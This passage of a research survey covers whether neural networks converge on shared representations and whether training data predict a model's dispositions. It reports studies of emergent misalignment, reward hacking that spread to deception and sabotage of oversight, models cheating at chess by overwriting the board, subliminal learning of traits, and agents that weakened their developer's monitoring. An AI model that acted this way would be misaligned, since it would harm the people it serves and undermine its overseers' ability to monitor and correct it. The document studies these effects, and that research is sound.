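If beaches appear in 10 percent of scenes, surfboards in 5 percent and both together in 2 percent, they appear together 4 times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.39. A learner that sees photographs and one that reads descriptions will both arrive at 1.39 if every scene has exactly one photograph and one description, and neither leaves anything out. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues accept that this may limit how alike the networks' representations become, and they found that longer captions made them more alike.

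"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the contravariance principle. Larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and they may be more strongly biased toward simple ones. The last two reasons concern the inner environment, so even the original hypothesis doesn't attribute convergence to the task alone.

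### How network size raises the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. One cause is width. Across random pairings of the inputs, the average CKA of two layers is

√(R₁ × R₂) / (*n* − 1)

where R₁ and R₂ are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their activity varies. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this formula in a later analysis. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 50 score 0.05 by chance, and two of dimension 400 score 0.39. The chance level of the nearest-neighbor score doesn't depend on width at all.

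The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that the pictures had the wrong ones, then repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero point, τ:

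calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below τ counts as zero. If τ is 0.40, a raw score of 0.46 becomes 0.10.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, which is still a trend but a much weaker one. The nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on a common global arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

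Part of that weakening may come from the calibration itself. Shi and colleagues found that the zero point follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that matches best. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the real one, calibration can turn a rise into a fall. They measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models in four families:

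| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Fixing the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, didn't change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. That isn't enough to support the Platonic hypothesis, because the result also depends on other choices. Rescaling the activity in another standard way changed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00. Two of the families also had only three model sizes. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

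### Neighbors, distances and fine detail

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which inputs are related with a global measure of how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this changes two things at once, the scale and whether the strength of the relations counts. The paper adds a global measure of which inputs are related. It draws each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two trees share, ignoring their lengths.

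After calibration, this overlap also rose with the models' ability, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbor score was 0.968 over the 204 pairs. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbor less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10 percent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39, the local score kept 39 percent of its value and the global score kept 35 percent. At a setting ten times as strict, each kept about 6 percent. Stricter weights are bound to lower the scores, but they also flattened the rise with ability. You and colleagues conclude that relations among inputs converge at both the local and global scales, but that exact distances converge much less.

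The evidence that more capable networks become more alike at the larger scale is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88 percent of the links two trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the local one, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. In nearly all pairs, the trees shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this extra overlap grows with model size.

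Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbors may not be very close. With millions to choose from, a vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When they increased the set to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they compared the nearest 1 percent of the set instead, so that the neighborhood grew with the set, the agreement between vision and language held steady.

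The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the models no longer followed the original trend, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

### Separating the problem, the data and the recipe

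Two networks might be alike inside because they had to solve the same problem, learned from the same data, or share an architecture or training method. In most collections of models, these factors vary together. For example, nearly all of the most capable language models are transformers that learned to predict much the same web text.

Shi and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how much similarity there is to explain. Each time they doubled the number of inputs, the nearest-neighbor score fell by about a third for pairs of a vision model and a language model, by 14 percent for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1 percent for pairs of small Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. Networks that share everything but the seed therefore agree in fine detail as well. The comparison doesn't show which of the shared factors matters.

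Some studies compare networks trained on the same data. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compares two versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, that were probably trained on the same dataset. A single rotation aligned their representations much better than those of models trained on different data. But both versions are vision transformers and differ mainly in how finely they divide a picture, so their architectures are very similar.

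Larger differences in architecture do seem to affect how similar networks are inside. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) covers 51 vision models from four families and finds that models are more similar within a family than between families. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's architecture family predicted similarity better than the organization that trained it or the source of its data. According to the paper, architecture and data are correlated, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

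The effect of architecture may shrink with more training. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), a network designed to resemble the visual system matched the visual cortex better than vision transformers did when both had seen few examples. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook that network. However, two networks can match the brain equally well without matching each other, since each may capture a different part of it.

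*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared the internal representations of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Two models could be similar on one dataset and different on another. How consistent the similarity was across datasets depended mainly on the models' training objectives, while architecture and size had little influence. This result concerns how consistent the similarity was, not how strong it was, and the models' objectives varied along with their other properties.

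The effect of training is easiest to separate from the effect of the task in a very small network. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Tripling one of those numbers and dividing the weights applied to it by three leaves the output unchanged, so the task does not determine the distances between representations. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any dataset size agreed closely on distances, or even on which representations were neighbors. When the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples upward. The architecture and data distribution were the same, so the difference came from the training recipe.

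In larger image classifiers, pairs of runs produced matching neighbors even without weight decay once they had 250,000 training pictures, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The small network shows that a training recipe can determine how alike two networks become, but not how often it does so in practice. Separating the three causes in a large language model would require training many such models, changing one ingredient at a time, which would be extremely expensive.

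### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

Another way to compare networks is by their errors. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common score therefore subtracts chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models match on 91 percent of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the score to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

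*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected from random guessing. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. After accounting for both, more accurate models still agreed more often on wrong answers. For two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the increase was 5 points on this leaderboard and 13.5 on another.

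Later studies found the same tendency elsewhere. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models. Their correlation with the errors of models whose weights are public was only 0.07. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

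Some of this agreement has little to do with the models' insides. A wrong option may be tempting to people as well as to networks. The answer key can also be wrong. If it is wrong on 2 percent of questions, those questions account for few of the errors of a model marked wrong on half the test, but they could be two-fifths of the errors of a model marked wrong on only 5 percent. Other good models would give the same answers to those questions. Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, however each one reasoned.

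Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connect the errors to internal activity. They asked 15 open models whether simple claims were true, and also fitted linear formulas to read the answer from each model's internal activity. The errors in these readouts correlated at 0.28 between models, about the same as the 0.25 for the models' written answers. So some of the similarity is already present in the internal activity, before a model puts its answer into words. However, the readouts were also fitted to labeled claims, which may have given them some errors in common.

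*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A good model of reality would explain why networks share correct answers, but not why they share mistakes. Overlapping training text is a plausible source of both, though none of these studies varied the text to find out.

### Similar representations, different mechanisms

A high similarity score shows that two networks arrange inputs in similar ways, but they may still compute different things. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that had learned several easy tasks and a group of networks that had learned harder ones. The first network matched the others better than they matched one another, yet its representations could not solve the hard tasks. The features that did solve them contributed less to the similarity score. Networks with identical outputs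 can also work differently inside, as the two that drew the same skull did.

Model stitching is a stricter test because the combined network has to work. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple linear map and check whether the combination still performs the task. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), this works well for convolutional networks that differ only in their starting weights. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies it to networks that predict how a simulated environment will change. Several stitched pairs could still plan actions, although architecture limited which networks were compatible. A successful stitch shows that the first network supplies information in a form the second can use, but the early layers of the two networks may have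 computed that information in different ways.

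## Whether training data and objective predict a model's dispositions

Two language models can represent the same inputs in similar ways and still differ in how honest or careful they are. Such a tendency is a disposition if it is stable and also appears in situations that training never covered. If the training task explains behavior, we should be able to predict a model's dispositions from the data and objective alone. Most tests of this idea since 2025 have used fine-tuning, because researchers can change a small dataset, train the same model again and compare the results.

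### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Some of these answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned in this sense if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

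*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the two controls in which the effect did not appear, fine-tuning on secure code and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. The second control matters more because the model still learned to write flawed code. Its broader behavior depended on what the conversation implied about why someone would write such code.

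The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20 percent came from eight questions chosen after the fact, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6 percent. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each on secure and on insecure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code it wrote "end the friendship", and after training on insecure code it described confronting the person with a gun.

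Other data have more dependable effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote good and bad answers to questions in eight further fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of the bad sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the good sets did not. The effect also occurs in small models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with under 1 percent after training on sound advice.

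### Misconduct learned from rewards

Unlike training on examples, reinforcement learning only scores what a model writes. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". A score contains little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward strengthened something the model could already represent.

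Reward hacking can have a similar effect. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Mia Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training on harmless examples of reward hacking caused emergent misalignment. The effect was weak or absent in two Qwen3 models. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models showed broad misconduct after reinforcement learning with a badly specified reward.

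The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward hacking generalizes widely. But Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight without broad misalignment. Knowing that training rewarded cheating is therefore not enough to predict how far the misconduct will spread.

### A preference passed on through numbers

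In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data seem to have no connection to the disposition. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favorite animal. This happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

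A made-up network with two weights shows how this is possible. Its score for some number is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and its liking for owls is *w*₁. Making the teacher like owls raises *w*₁ by 1, which also raises the number score by 1. A student that starts from the same weights and is trained only to match the teacher's number score moves both weights by 0.5, so its liking for owls rises by 0.5. In a different network where the liking for owls is *w*₁ − *w*₂, the same training on the same numbers would leave it unchanged.

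Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what a teacher and student must share for the student to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. They used small Pythia models trained on the same text, some of which shared random starting weights and some of which saw the text in the same order. They trained students under many settings and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise, in percentage points, among those students.

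| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All four rows are well above chance, and Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between different architectures. A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually small without one.

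They also found that much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. Random lists with the same frequencies as the teacher's still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in four larger OLMo models. A statistician could detect such a pattern in the data but would have no way to tell that it would produce a preference for owls.

Subliminal learning can pass on skills and a tendency to cheat, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27 to 44 percent, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by methods such as overwriting the board. Students trained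 on its number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

### The same data under a different training constraint

A shared base model still leaves room for the learning method to matter. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

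W(new) = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, and the rank *r* is the number of columns in B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning can adjust 16.8 million numbers separately, while a rank-1 correction has only 8,192 numbers to adjust.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. A Qwen model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

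In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attributed the peak at middling ranks to the learning rate, which needs to be higher for lower ranks. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time, while a rank-1 student did so 87 percent of the time. Both figures are best cases, because they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest effect for each student.

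This is probably the clearest evidence that data and objective don't determine a disposition. Both students started from the same model and learned from the same examples with the same objective, and differed only in how training could change their weights.

Feng and colleagues also made high-rank students acquire the preference by penalizing large changes to the weights or by adding more distinct examples. They suggest that all these constraints favor simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate adjustments. If so, the effect isn't specific to LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed subliminal learning in a small model under full fine-tuning, which supports this conclusion.

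### An instruction that changes the lesson

Researchers can also change what a model learns from a set of answers by adding a sentence to the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took arithmetic problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering on other topics. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the test prompts left it out, the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals.

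They then fine-tuned models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misconduct elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this misconduct fell from about 20 to about 3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of flawed code did not help.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. If a model already assigns high probability to malicious code after such a prompt, training puts little pressure on it to change its behavior without the prompt. The educational request in the original experiment may have worked the same way.

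In another test, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and that one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. So the effect of a sentence in the training data depends on what the network has already learned about that sentence.

This makes some effects predictable. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that how strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training predicts how the instruction will change that trait in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions meant to bring out bad medical advice or general misconduct often failed, perhaps because the untrained model refused them. A request to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

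Inoculation doesn't remove the disposition completely. Some prompts could still bring out broad misconduct in Tan and colleagues' models. One was "You write insecure code", which wasn't used in training and didn't instruct the model to be malicious.

### A familiar character or a simpler solution

One explanation of these results is that fine-tuning selects a character the model learned in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a version of this explanation that Samuel Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. On this view, a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Further fine-tuning shifts the model toward whichever character best explains the new examples.

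Bayes' rule can show why the stated purpose of the code would matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious character starts out 1,000 times less probable than a helpful one but is 10 times as likely to hide a flaw in its code. Five examples of such code multiply the odds of malice by 10⁵, from 1:1,000 to 100:1. If the user has asked for flawed code to use in a class, both characters would write it, so the odds stay at 1:1,000.

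Studies of models' internal activity and of their behavior both support this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Story Imprinting* reports that models trained on third-person stories about human characters took on some of the characters' traits in their own role as assistants.

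The account also helps explain a result that would be hard to predict from the data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became somewhat misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. Perhaps people who announce odd tastes in web text are also more hostile on average. But this explanation came after the result, and it would have been just as easy to explain why the models became harmlessly eccentric instead.

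The Bayesian argument also doesn't explain why training would favor a thoroughly malicious character over one who hides flaws in code but is otherwise kind. As in CoinRun, both fit the training data equally well, so the malicious character must have some other advantage.

The rival explanation is that the general solution is easier for the network to learn. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and Feng and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a general shift toward misconduct reached a lower loss than a change confined to one subject, and was more stable. Soligo's group could train a model to give bad advice of only one kind by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior elsewhere. Without something like this penalty, training tends not to produce the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied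 how the learning rate changed during training and never found a run that produced a meaningfully better-behaved model at the same loss.

A result from Schreiber and Goldstein doesn't fit this explanation well. They saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that, on average, the models had acquired 93 percent of the coding skill before any misalignment appeared. If the general solution were the easiest from the start, skill and misconduct should have appeared together. A possible reason for the gap is that a test of coding skill levels off while the training loss is still falling. In most of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' experiments, misconduct increased as the training loss fell.

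The two explanations overlap, because a villain character learned in pretraining may be what makes the general solution easy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the cause as still contested. It also warns that misalignment scores change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, which makes experiments harder to compare.

### Forecasts from reading the data

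*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasters can predict how fine-tuning changes a model's dispositions. A forecaster sees a dataset and a description of a model, and estimates the chance that fine-tuning will significantly increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. The test covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, and measures each fault with multiple-choice questions.

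The score, like the one in *EvalDetectBench*, measures how well a forecaster ranks the cases, and guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models that forecast their own behavior scored 0.45.

A more structured method reached 0.80. One language model searched the dataset and reported its harmful patterns, and another rated how coherently the examples pointed toward each fault. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the untrained model already showed it. Chen and colleagues tested the method on new datasets and on five models more capable than any they had used to fit the formula.

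Reading the data is therefore informative. But the formula relies on the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs, so it doesn't derive dispositions from the data and objective alone. It has also been tested only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples at a time.

Chen and colleagues also broke down the variation in whether a fault appeared by source. The type of fault accounted for 8 percent, the dataset for 33 percent and the model for 19 percent. The remaining 40 percent came from particular combinations of model and dataset, though part of that is measurement noise. If the data alone determined dispositions, the model and the combinations would explain little of the variation.

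### Forecasts that use the model's own activity

A second group of methods measures how a particular network responds to the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the persona vectors mentioned earlier. Researchers collect the model's internal activity while it produces answers that show a trait, and again while it produces answers that don't:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

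Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, also used it to screen training data. They measured how far along the vector a dataset's answers lie, compared with the answers the model would have given on its own. If the difference is large, training on the dataset may strengthen the trait.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared using a model's activity with using written descriptions of values to predict how training on one value affects others. They trained four base models on one value at a time, 49 in all, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. Similarity between the descriptions of two values had almost no correlation with whether training on one affected the other (0.05), while the best methods that used the model's activity reached 0.45. Training can link values that sound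 unrelated. For example, they cite a study in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The difference is even clearer in subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activity, its number lists had almost no effect on students. They then added each animal's direction to a Qwen model that hadn't been trained on the lists and measured how much it liked the animal. This predicted which of 16 animals a student would come to prefer (correlation 0.75). For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction had no effect, and subliminal learning failed too.

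Forecasts of size are much less reliable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activity over a dataset and added the average to its activity while it answered test questions. They did this with datasets that carried hidden preferences but that looked harmless to people and to GPT-4o. The figures give how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
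|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close, the third is far too low, and the last is in the wrong direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the one that worked best, so even the close matches are weaker evidence than they look.

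These methods require the network's weights, but not an understanding of its mechanism. When they predict better than someone reading the training data, they use information about the inner environment.

### Tracing a disposition back to its examples

Data attribution works in the other direction. It starts from something a trained model does and estimates which training examples were responsible. One method, the influence function, estimates how a measured behavior *f* would change if training had given slightly more weight to an example *z*:

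influence of *z* = −∇*f* · H⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*f* and ∇*L*(*z*) are the gradients of the behavior and of the loss on the example, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, and ∇*f* is 3, ∇*L*(*z*) is −0.5 and H is 2. The influence is then 0.75, so more emphasis on the example would strengthen the behavior.

Every term depends on the trained weights, so the method can explain a disposition in terms of data only after the model has been trained. It is also an approximation for small changes. Paulo and Jaburi (2026) nevertheless used attribution of this general kind to modulate emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it does not do so reliably.

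Vetter and colleagues tried to trace misaligned behavior back to pretraining. They identified features that could make a model misaligned, then searched a million web pages for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power, as the character account predicts. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as questions and answers. The topic alone was therefore not enough, and either the format or the machine-written phrasing also mattered. The web pages were only a stand-in for the models' actual pretraining data, which the developers have not published.

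### Why the average loss is easier to predict

Forecasting looks far more successful when the quantity is the loss itself. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred language models with N weights that had trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 1.91 if the data is doubled. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts hold only while the training recipe stays much the same, and the fitted numbers include the effects of the architecture and the learning rule.

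The loss is an average over the whole training distribution, so errors on different texts tend to cancel out. But a disposition may affect behavior on very few inputs. Suppose that only one token in a million comes from a situation that would reveal malice, and that a malicious model's loss is higher by 5 on those tokens. Its average loss would be only 0.000005 higher, so a forecast of the average could be correct to four decimal places without revealing whether the model is malicious.

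Dispositions also show in situations absent from the training data, where the loss doesn't measure behavior. Even a developer with full access to the training records may be unable to explain such behavior afterwards. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

### Whether pretraining counts as data

Defenders of the task view can fairly reply that the forecaster in these experiments isn't shown most of the training data. Six thousand coding examples are a tiny part of what GPT-4o learned from, and a villainous persona that fine-tuning brings out must have been learned earlier. Pretraining text is training data too, and engineers specified the objective of predicting it.

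Some evidence also supports it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early copies of the OLMo 3 model that could still steer the finished assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining text about AI still influenced a model's behavior after later training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two developers, and the models' persona vectors still arranged the values in very similar ways (average correlation 0.84), as one would expect if broadly similar text had shaped them.

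The reply explains nothing if it can attribute any disposition to pretraining after the fact. Web text describes saints, villains and eccentrics, so a defender has to predict which character a dataset will bring out, or change the pretraining text and predict how the model's dispositions will change.

Even the complete history of the data, together with the objective, leaves out the random starting weights and the way training can change the weights. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order but from different starting weights passed on very little of a preference. In Feng and colleagues' student models, the way training could change the weights made the difference between 3 and 87 percent.

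The task view therefore holds in a weaker form. Training data, including pretraining data, explain much about which dispositions a model can acquire and which ones a new dataset is likely to strengthen, but they don't determine whether a particular network will acquire a given disposition, or how strongly. Running the network on the new data before training and measuring its response currently predicts this better than reading the data alone.
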